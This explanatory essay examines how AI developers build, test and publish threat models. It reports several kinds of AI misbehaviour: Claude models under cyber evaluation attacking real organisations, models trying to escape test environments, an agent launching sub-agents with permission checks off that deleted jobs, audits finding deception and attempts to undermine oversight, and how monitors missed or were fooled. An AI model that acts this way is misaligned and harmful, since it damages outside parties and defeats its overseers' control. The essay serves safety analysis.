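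Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation. In the April 2026 version, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage. It recommends only moderate protection for the model's weights, since the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

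Google DeepMind and OpenAI disagree less than their decisions suggest, because both expect society to provide much of the defence. Google DeepMind treats this as a reason for less stringent security, while OpenAI treated it as a reason to handle persuasion elsewhere. In practice, only Google DeepMind has a threshold to test models against before release. But it has published no figure for a "substantial" change, and because it classifies manipulation as misuse, the threshold does not cover a slant or an emotional dependence that nobody intended.

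OpenAI's criteria are a sensible way to choose among sudden catastrophes, but they exclude most diffuse harms almost by definition. A stolen election may not kill anyone, and a slow harm qualifies only if nobody can remedy it, which may not be clear until late. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI did not even keep persuasion as a research category, which it uses for risks it does not yet understand well enough to track. The criticism is fair because a research category would have committed the company to developing a threat model and better measurements without delaying any releases.

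### Should society wait and watch?

The case for leaving diffuse harms to social monitoring after release is strongest for political persuasion. Its total effect depends on what people choose to talk about, which paid experiments can't measure. The one long trial found an effect about a tenth as large as that of a single open conversation. Companies can also change a chatbot's instructions quickly once someone discovers a problem.

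A slow harm may still be irreversible. An election result stands even if voters' opinions later drift back. An agency can switch off a model more easily than it can rehire the experienced staff it dismissed, and people who have lost influence over an institution may also have lost the means to make it change course. Monitoring may detect the change too late, or may fail to attribute it to AI because, once nearly everyone uses chatbots, no unaffected group is left for comparison.

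That last problem can be partly solved, but only by acting early. Researchers can survey users and institutions before a product spreads, and a company can introduce a major change to a random subset of users first. For persuasion, a modest test before release followed by audits and monitoring seems proportionate to the evidence so far. Gradual disempowerment has no comparable trial, so it makes more sense for an institution to keep enough trained staff to work without an AI system until it has tested whether they can still catch the system's mistakes.

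## What do threat models miss, and can open-ended exploration find it?

Gradual harms are hard to test because they have no decisive step. Other dangers go untested because nobody thought of them, or because someone considered them and left them out. Each of these problems leaves a gap in coverage, and the right fix depends on what is missing.

| What is missing | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
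| A harm | Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks | A new threat model |
| An actor | Anthropic had not considered the contractors who could use its models with the biological filters off | Another attacker profile, with its own access |
| A route to a listed harm | AI models attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability | A new branch on the tree |
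| A test for a listed route | Anthropic's February report has no test of whether a model helps someone deploy a biological weapon | A proxy task, or an argument that none is necessary |
| A condition in the test | Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution | More variation in the test's setting |

Some gaps in threat models are deliberate. Anthropic designed the security around its model weights to stop most non-state attackers. It explicitly left out state programmes that target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. Outsiders can at least see that gap and argue about it, which they could not do with the contractors.

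Other gaps are partial. In one route in the February report, Claude manipulates decisions inside a major government. Anthropic believed that governments accounted for most of the sabotage risk outside frontier AI developers. But it relied on a few "very lightweight assessments" in expecting Claude to behave no differently in government settings.

### When the test is the route to harm

Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models' prompts described their environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding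 between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments, had left a connection open.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in a test where it deliberately allowed internet access. According to rud.is, models acted against real targets in ten of 122 runs.

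In most cyber threat models, a person uses an AI model to attack someone. Evaluators then measure the model's ability with its safeguards off, in an environment that seems harmless because its contents are fictional. In these incidents nobody intended an attack, and the assessment gave the models the goal, the tools and the opportunity. Anthropic concluded that a capable agent can be a substantial threat even in an environment with no sensitive information, and that developers need to model such threats differently.

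Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it said it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 had kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points.

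A properly isolated environment would have prevented all four incidents, so the operational explanation is right. But it doesn't explain why the models behaved so badly once isolation had failed.

### Can a list of pathways be sufficient?

Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, including holding back effort on safety research, escaping with its own weights and manipulating governments. In February, Anthropic claimed that these pathways, together with others that similar defences would address, covered the vast majority of the risk, but it declined to argue that the list was sufficient.

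In August the company went further and claimed that its threat modelling was sufficient. It argued that it had thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and that these were the routes it could identify. For each, it argued that the route was unlikely or that it would detect the problem and limit the harm.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the threat modelling useful and necessary but rejects the claim that it is sufficient. He argues that ruling out eight pathways is little evidence against a ninth unless the eight are a "held out test set", meaning that nobody had them in mind when designing the defences. Otherwise, the defences may block those eight pathways without blocking others.

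Suppose a company designed its defences without seeing a set of eight pathways, and the defences then stopped all eight. If the eight were a random sample of possible pathways, this result would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with defences that miss up to 31% of new pathways. If the company had built the defences around those eight, the result would put no such limit on the miss rate.

Anthropic's best reply, which it made in February, is that general defences such as monitoring should also stop routes that nobody listed. The summer's incidents were an accidental check on this claim, because some of Anthropic's defences were not designed for such incidents. None of these defences was protecting the tests at the time, so Anthropic later ran them on the transcripts of the first three incidents.

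| Defence | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber filters from released models | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Check on each action, used in Anthropic's coding product | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
| Later review of logged activity by another model | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Flagged it, but probably only because the model described the harm |

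The reviewing model missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers hid that reasoning, the reviewing model flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic has since built live monitors that reliably catch all of these incidents, but that success is weaker evidence about whether they would catch an unforeseen kind of incident, because their designers knew what to look for.

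This mixed record fits the February claim better than the August one. General defences cover some unlisted routes, but the cyber filters, which did best here, are normally turned off during hacking tests.

Mowshowitz also objects that the August threat model covers only intentional harm, while the February version also included honest mistakes. A case from the same report shows why the omission matters. According to rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and it started other agents that ran with their permission checks off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Staff noticed only because the jobs were missing.

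### Why Anthropic leaves out cyberattacks

Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the core threat models. As he understands it, the company left them out because they are not catastrophic enough on their own. This fits Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

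The policy also requires Anthropic to publish its criteria for choosing threat models. In February, Anthropic gave priority to harms that are likely and very damaging, that AI clearly makes worse, and that give little early warning. It did not explain how well cyberattacks meet these criteria. Cyberattacks are common and AI clearly contributes to them, but because defenders see so many, they get more warning than they would of an epidemic.

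A short list of risks has advantages, and Anthropic argues that studying a few risks closely produces better safeguards than analyzing many thinly. In practice, though, the company could not keep cyber risks out of its assessments. rud.is calls cyber the biggest cause of change in the August report. Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the AI Security Institute's test, although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating. It had also kept Mythos 5 from general release because of the model's hacking ability.

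These were cautious decisions, but outsiders cannot predict when Anthropic will make the next one because its policy, unlike OpenAI's, has no cyber threshold.

### Looking for hazards systematically

Safety engineers try to avoid gaps by working through a description of the whole system instead of relying on whatever dangers come to mind. One method is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed. Analysts first draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each control action, they then ask whether harm could follow if:

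1. nobody takes the action;
2. someone takes it in the wrong circumstances;
3. it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
4. it stops too soon or continues too long.

In a hacking test, one control action is cutting off the internet. Asking the first question about it quickly raises the possibility that the developer and its contractor each think the other has done it. Another is telling the model which systems it may attack, which Anthropic's prompts did not do. A third is stopping a run that goes wrong. The runs in the four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, and nobody was watching the logs in real time.

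This analysis is much easier after the event. It would have helped only if someone had included the test environment in the diagram, because even a complete hazard analysis covers only the system that analysts draw.

It is also slow. The talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot analysis of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and produced a 60-page report with nine representative pathways. Studying real deployments also revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

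### Using models to explore other models

Open-ended exploration starts with the model's behaviour and asks afterwards whether anything in it could cause harm. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) automated part of this in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. One model acts as a scientist and another, or a second copy of the same one, as its subject:

1. The scientist sees a selection of earlier tasks and results, and proposes a new task with a way to score it.
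2. The program finds the most similar earlier tasks, and the scientist decides whether the new one is different enough to be interesting.
3. The subject attempts the task, and the program records the score.
4. The new task joins the archive, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers tried this method on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. It generated thousands of distinct tasks, which the researchers grouped into dozens of broader areas of ability and failure. In surveys, people mostly agreed with the automatic scores.

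The method can reveal a skill that nobody thought to test. To tell whether a surprising success is dangerous, someone still has to work out who could use the skill and for what. The search is also limited to tasks the scientist model can come up with, and when the same model both proposes and attempts the tasks, the two roles share the same blind spots.

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, explores how a model behaves more than what it can do. A researcher writes a short seed instruction, such as one to test whether the model will deceive its employer. An auditor model turns this into a scenario, plays the user, and invents the results of any tools the target model uses. The auditor can also go back and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcripts for many kinds of bad behaviour, so people can read the worst ones first.

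Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Some models also tried to report harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, as wrongdoing. A designer working from a list of catastrophic harms probably wouldn't look for this behaviour, although an agent that makes false accusations could do real damage.

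Anthropic runs automated audits before it releases a model, but it found that these had given no warning of misalignment as severe as in the summer's incidents. It is now adding impossible tasks, scenarios with several agents, and runs that last thousands of turns. The auditor also has to invent a convincing world. If its messages sound AI-written, the target model may correctly conclude that the scenario isn't real, and its behaviour is then weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

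### What people and records can add

Skilled people can explore with less structure and follow up on anything that looks wrong. According to rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Mowshowitz notes that none was as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about. This is mildly reassuring about how complete Anthropic's list of weaknesses was, but the monitoring still had the more severe ones.

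Bounties bring in more people, but those people tend to look for what the bounty pays for. Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks gives nobody a reason to check whether the filters are running on a contractor's platform.

Records of real use can reveal things that no tester would have tried. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), for example, uses cases of misuse to argue that AI helps attackers more across the whole course of an attack than in developing exploits. But records are useful only if people keep and review them. Members of Congress complained in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar that the earliest incident Anthropic had then disclosed went unnoticed for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Keeping records also reduces privacy. rud.is reports that Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable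 models for 30 days, partly because some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone, and expects resistance from customers who have paid for no retention.

### Which approach can rule out a danger?

| Method | Coverage | How easy the result is to interpret | Main cost | Support for a rule-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis with derived tests | Whatever is in the diagram | Easy: each test has a stated link to harm | Months of expert time | Good for a listed route, if the tests are sound |
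| Automated capability discovery | Many skills, within the scientist's imagination | Hard: skills have no link to harm yet | Computing, then sorting the results | Weak |
| Automated auditing | Many variations on the seed instructions | Moderate: a transcript shows what happened, but not why | Computing and human reading | A limit on how often something happens in the conditions sampled |
| Expert probing and bounties | Wherever the experts choose to look | Usually easy | Skilled time and prizes | Weak, unless the search was long and well defined |
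| Study of real use | Whatever has happened and left a record | Easy for a single case | Storage, review and privacy | None for things that have not happened yet |

Exploration is bad at ruling things out because a search that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. If an auditor runs 60 independent conversations and sees no harmful behaviour, the true rate in such conversations could still be almost 5%. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so an evaluator sampling runs at random from the same mix would need about 70,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one such case. This estimate is rough because four of the six were attempts at the same exercise. If the sample never included an open connection, no number of runs would be enough.

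But exploration can help estimate how many hazards a list leaves out. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably found about half of all hazards, which would put the total at about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so roughly five are missing. If 14 hazards had been on both lists, the estimated total would be about 21, which is how many the teams would already have found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations.

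The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Two teams that use the same AI model, or have read the same eight pathways, will find too many of the same hazards and think their list is nearly complete. An exploratory team that has not seen the developer's threat models would therefore be worth paying for, even though it would waste some time rediscovering familiar problems.

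A decision about release still has to rely mainly on derived tests, because they are the only tests considered here that are designed to show that a model cannot complete a particular step. Exploration is better for checking the list from which those tests were derived. Skipping it would mean trusting that the first list was right.

### From a surprise to a threat model

A surprising transcript is an anecdote until someone works out what the model's behaviour depended on. Anthropic reran the models from different points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the signs of a real environment became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The two models had therefore caused similar harm for different reasons, and a test for only one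 of those reasons would have missed the other.

With this information, a designer can fill in the usual parts of a threat model. The threat actor is a model under test, with its safeguards off. Its resources are the tools in the test environment and a connection that nobody knows about. In the harm pathway, the model gets a task with no permitted solution, looks elsewhere for one, dismisses signs that the target is real, and attacks an outside organisation. The defences are isolation, clear limits on the task, and live monitoring. Isolation is the bottleneck, because the model cannot reach outsiders as long as isolation holds.

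Anthropic then built tests of what models do when isolation fails. In one, the only solution to a hacking task lies outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. To check whether the problem was limited to hacking, the researchers also gave models ordinary programming work. Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

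In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face case, none of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. A developer could therefore treat cheating during training as a possible warning sign and look for it long before a model takes a hacking test.

The improvement in newer models may not carry over to real systems. In the hacking replication, newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The new tests will also become less informative as developers train models and build monitors with them in mind. To answer Mowshowitz's objection next time, a developer would have to withhold some newly discovered routes from the people who design its defences, and use them only to test whether those defences work on unfamiliar routes. But this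 would delay a specific fix for a known danger, which is hard to justify unless existing safeguards can contain the danger in the meantime.

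## How are threat models updated, published and checked?

A threat model describes the world at one date, but attackers, tools and defences keep changing. Anthropic reviews its threat models in its regular risk reports. The August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz remarks that a month's delay now seems long. Some events should prompt a revision before the next report.

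| Event | What changes in the threat model | Tests that lose their value |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | The part AI plays; the bottleneck may move to another step | Tests that the new model passes easily, which can no longer support a rule-out |
| New tools or cheaper materials | The baseline and the actor's resources | Uplift trials with an outdated control group; tests of steps that an attacker can now pay someone else to do |
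| Changed defences | The defences, and the time or number of attempts an attacker needs | Red-team results against the old safeguards; end-to-end tests on networks with the old protections |
| An incident | The steps or the actor; the threat model may need a new branch | Tests that assumed the failed defence was working |
| Evidence about real misusers | The actor, and what that actor already has | Trials whose participants do not resemble the real users |

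A change in the baseline is easy to miss because the old test still produces a score. In Anthropic's planning trial, the ratio was about 2.5 (63% with Claude, 25% without). If free open-weight models now let the comparison group score 45%, the ratio for the same Claude model would be only 1.4, although attackers would be better prepared than before. Developers can avoid this problem by reporting the absolute scores as well as the ratio. Stelling and colleagues raise a related concern that if developers measure their risk relative to competitors, every company's standards could decline at the same time.

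### Anthropic's reworded thresholds

Anthropic changed two of its thresholds between its February and August 2026 reports. In February, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research in key fields. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the policy's threshold for AI research by August as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Progress could double well before research is fully automated, so the new wording covers the case that METR had criticised the February argument for missing.

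The change to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons was more contentious. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. It would have been much harder to argue that they fell short of the old one.

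The old wording had become difficult to use. Zhang quotes Anthropic's February warning that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" with its existing methods. The new definitions are more specific. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also defended changes to the company's safety policy in general as necessary for flexibility.

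There is a reasonable case for changing the weapons threshold from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute." Even a textbook can significantly help someone, while the new wording identifies a bottleneck, the shortage of experts, that evaluators can test directly. Suppose a team scores 30 points on a harmless research task without a specialist, 70 with one, and 55 with a model instead. The model has closed 25 points of the 40-point gap, or about 63%. That is significant help but only a partial substitute, so the developer still has to decide how much of the gap a model must close to meet the threshold.

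This test would also miss a specialist who scores 90 with the model's help. Mowshowitz accepts expert substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. The omission could matter soon, because *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, reports that Claude Mythos Preview could save even experts substantial time.

Mowshowitz objects more broadly to developers changing a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes have to become more lenient, because otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones. But he wants much stronger reasons for changing a rule in response to a pending event, because a company in a hurry to release a model can easily rationalise the change. He also expects developers to be cautious about a model that is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. Anthropic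 did something like this when it gave recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, stronger biological safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the models needed them.

Such caution depends on the company's judgement at the time, which a threshold was supposed to constrain. The August report lists the changes, so readers can at least see that the thresholds moved. The report would be more convincing if the company assessed each current model under both wordings, explained any difference, and used only the new wording for later models.

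### Who was trying to misuse Claude for biology?

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of possible biological misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) withholds the names of institutions, countries and key techniques.

| User | Work | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists on a reseller's platform | A grant application to enhance a virus, with the work planned at a military institute | Filters blocked the initial requests; Claude later helped edit research documents |
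| A researcher outside the countries Anthropic serves | Planned experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Weeks of help with planning and analysis, from weaker models only |
| One of more than a dozen customers sharing a reseller's account | A grant application on how certain viruses evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | A collection of venom molecules, with medical aims | Helped build it, along with a system for designing variants |
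| A researcher working for a national programme | Computer redesign of toxins | Helped with the research; the user asked it to keep progress reports vague |

These users were working scientists, and several had ties to state or military bodies. They are closer to the expert-backed teams in Anthropic's threat model for novel weapons than to the novice attacker in its threat model for known weapons. Anthropic says the safeguards on its older models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

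The cases don't show that novices are rare or harmless. Anthropic chose them because they were notable. It considers openly malicious requests a sign of an unsophisticated user, whom its safeguards are likely to stop. It also doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines or medicines.

That uncertainty complicates a threat model whose pathway starts with someone's intention to cause harm. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. In such a programme, the intention is the institution's, so a scientist could honestly tell a chatbot that the work was peaceful. Evaluators would have to consider the whole project, including who was funding it and where the work would happen, because individual requests might all look legitimate.

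The cases should also change what the threat model assumes about access. After Anthropic banned the first platform's accounts in May, its operator was back within days, so a safeguard test that counts a ban as a long delay would overstate the ban's effect. The developer had also programmed the platform to send other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse, so the baseline should include help from those models.

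Trials with novices therefore cannot measure how much a model helps such users. Trials with PhD-level experts fit better, but the participants would also need weeks to use the model for planning, analysis and writing, as these researchers did. In the second case, Anthropic thought the help was limited and mostly clerical because its filters had confined the user to weaker models, which is some evidence that the safeguards worked. But the Opus 5 case involved a much stronger model, and the filters allowed it because the application was about weakening a virus.

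### What does a reader need in order to check a threat model?

A developer should publish its threat model in enough detail that someone outside the company can disagree with a particular part of it.

| What to publish | What a reader should be able to answer |
|---|---|
| Actor | Could someone recruit trial participants from this description? |
| Steps | Is there a missing step, or another route to the same goal? |
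| Reason for each bottleneck | What evidence shows that this step stops people? |
| Link from step to test | Which parts of the real step does the test leave out? |
| Evidence that would change the conclusion | Which score, incident or fall in price would make the developer think again? |

STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, helps most with the last two rows. Under it, developers should explain what each test measures and how that relates to a threat model, give a sample question, and describe how testers tried to draw out the AI model's full ability. They should also report human scores for comparison and explain which results would have led to a different conclusion. A three-page template is included, so following the standard should not take much work. But the standard is for reporting tests, and a developer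 could follow it closely without explaining why a particular step is a bottleneck.

SaferAI's December 2025 ratings cover twelve developers' safety policies as a whole. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could improve a lot by copying one another. That company would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, its lowest score in the four areas. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks.

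The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without publishing a list of changes or a clear reason. If a company never states how much risk it accepts, outsiders may not notice when it starts to accept more. However, the ratings measure what companies have written, and a company could be more or less careful in practice than its policy suggests.

A developer can also choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results. Zhang proposes that developers fix their assumptions about the threat actor beforehand, as medical researchers do when they register how they will analyse a trial. Suppose a model helps attackers, and a developer runs four independent trials with different kinds of participant, each with a 60% chance of detecting the help. There is an 87% chance that at least one trial finds nothing, and the developer could then pick that trial's attacker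 as the relevant one. If the developer had registered one of the four in advance, the chance of a falsely reassuring result would be 40%.

Registration can't make a bad profile accurate. It could also discourage a developer from updating the profile when new evidence arrives, unless the rules allow dated amendments. For example, a developer that had registered novices as its only threat actor should have been free to add experts after the September cases, as long as it still reported the original trial.

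### How independent are the outside reviewers?

Anthropic gave METR limited access to review the misalignment threat model in its August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after seeing the company's comments but did not change its conclusions.

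Mowshowitz summarises the review as questioning Anthropic's methodology but affirming that the risk was low. METR had reached a similarly divided verdict on the February section about automated research. The second version of that review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Outside criticism can therefore improve a risk report after publication. But a reviewer may agree with a risk rating for their own reasons, so their agreement does not show that the developer's threat model is sound.

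A company's veto over publication can affect what readers learn even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid one. Readers also cannot know how many unfavourable reviews were never published. Anthropic gave up its veto for a new arrangement announced on 15 October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to act as embedded assessors. They can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

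Amodei compared such assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors work for the government and banks cannot opt out of supervision. Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to check a company that employs thousands. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no cash payment from those companies, but it accepts free use of their models for research.

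These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to think it cannot find or report problems. In November it said publicly that Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning threshold by July. Six people with good access can find things that no outsider could, but they have to choose where to look, and they may hesitate to publish something that could end their access. A fixed term that the company could not cut short would help, as would a second assessor with fewer ties to the industry.

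Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request an external review of a risk report, but it did not do so for the August report. That report does include a review of its misalignment section by Claude, though a model is hardly an independent judge of whether it is misaligned. According to Mowshowitz, Claude shared his sensible concern that a company which knows what it will measure may improve the measurements more than the model.

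### What does the law require?

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified risk management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

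These rules make developers document their approach but largely let them choose the threat actor and tests. The rules may also encourage developers to keep their legal commitments separate from their more ambitious policies. Anthropic says its risk reports are not meant to cover every regulatory requirement, and it handles the rest in other documents. Mowshowitz reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended that framework as necessary for flexibility.

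### How much can a developer keep secret?

An attacker could learn from a full biological threat model which steps are hardest and where the defences are weak. There is a good case for withholding that information, and for leaving out names that could put scientists in danger, as Anthropic did in September. Companies also withhold information for commercial reasons. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November study to avoid speeding up other developers. Safety and commercial reasons overlap here, because faster AI research is one of Anthropic's threat models, and a reader cannot tell how much each contributed.

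METR's two autumn reviews also suggest that greater access may not bring greater public transparency. The October review had no redactions, while the November study drew on much more private data but could not show readers most of its key evidence. METR partly made up for this by disclosing that redactions had occurred and listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also had the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such statements show readers how much they must rely on the reviewer's judgement.

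A threat model can be kept secret and still be seriously scrutinised if someone independent can read it and publish a verdict. In its 2006 review of nuclear security, the GAO criticised how officials had chosen the assumed attacker, but did not reveal the weapons in dispute. AI developers could similarly publish the actor, the broad steps and the reason for each conclusion, while giving the sensitive details to a regulator or an embedded assessor.

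A developer could register even a secret threat model before testing by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. Altering a single word of the document would almost certainly change the code. Later, an assessor with access to the full document could recalculate the code and confirm that the developer had not changed the assumed attacker after seeing the results.
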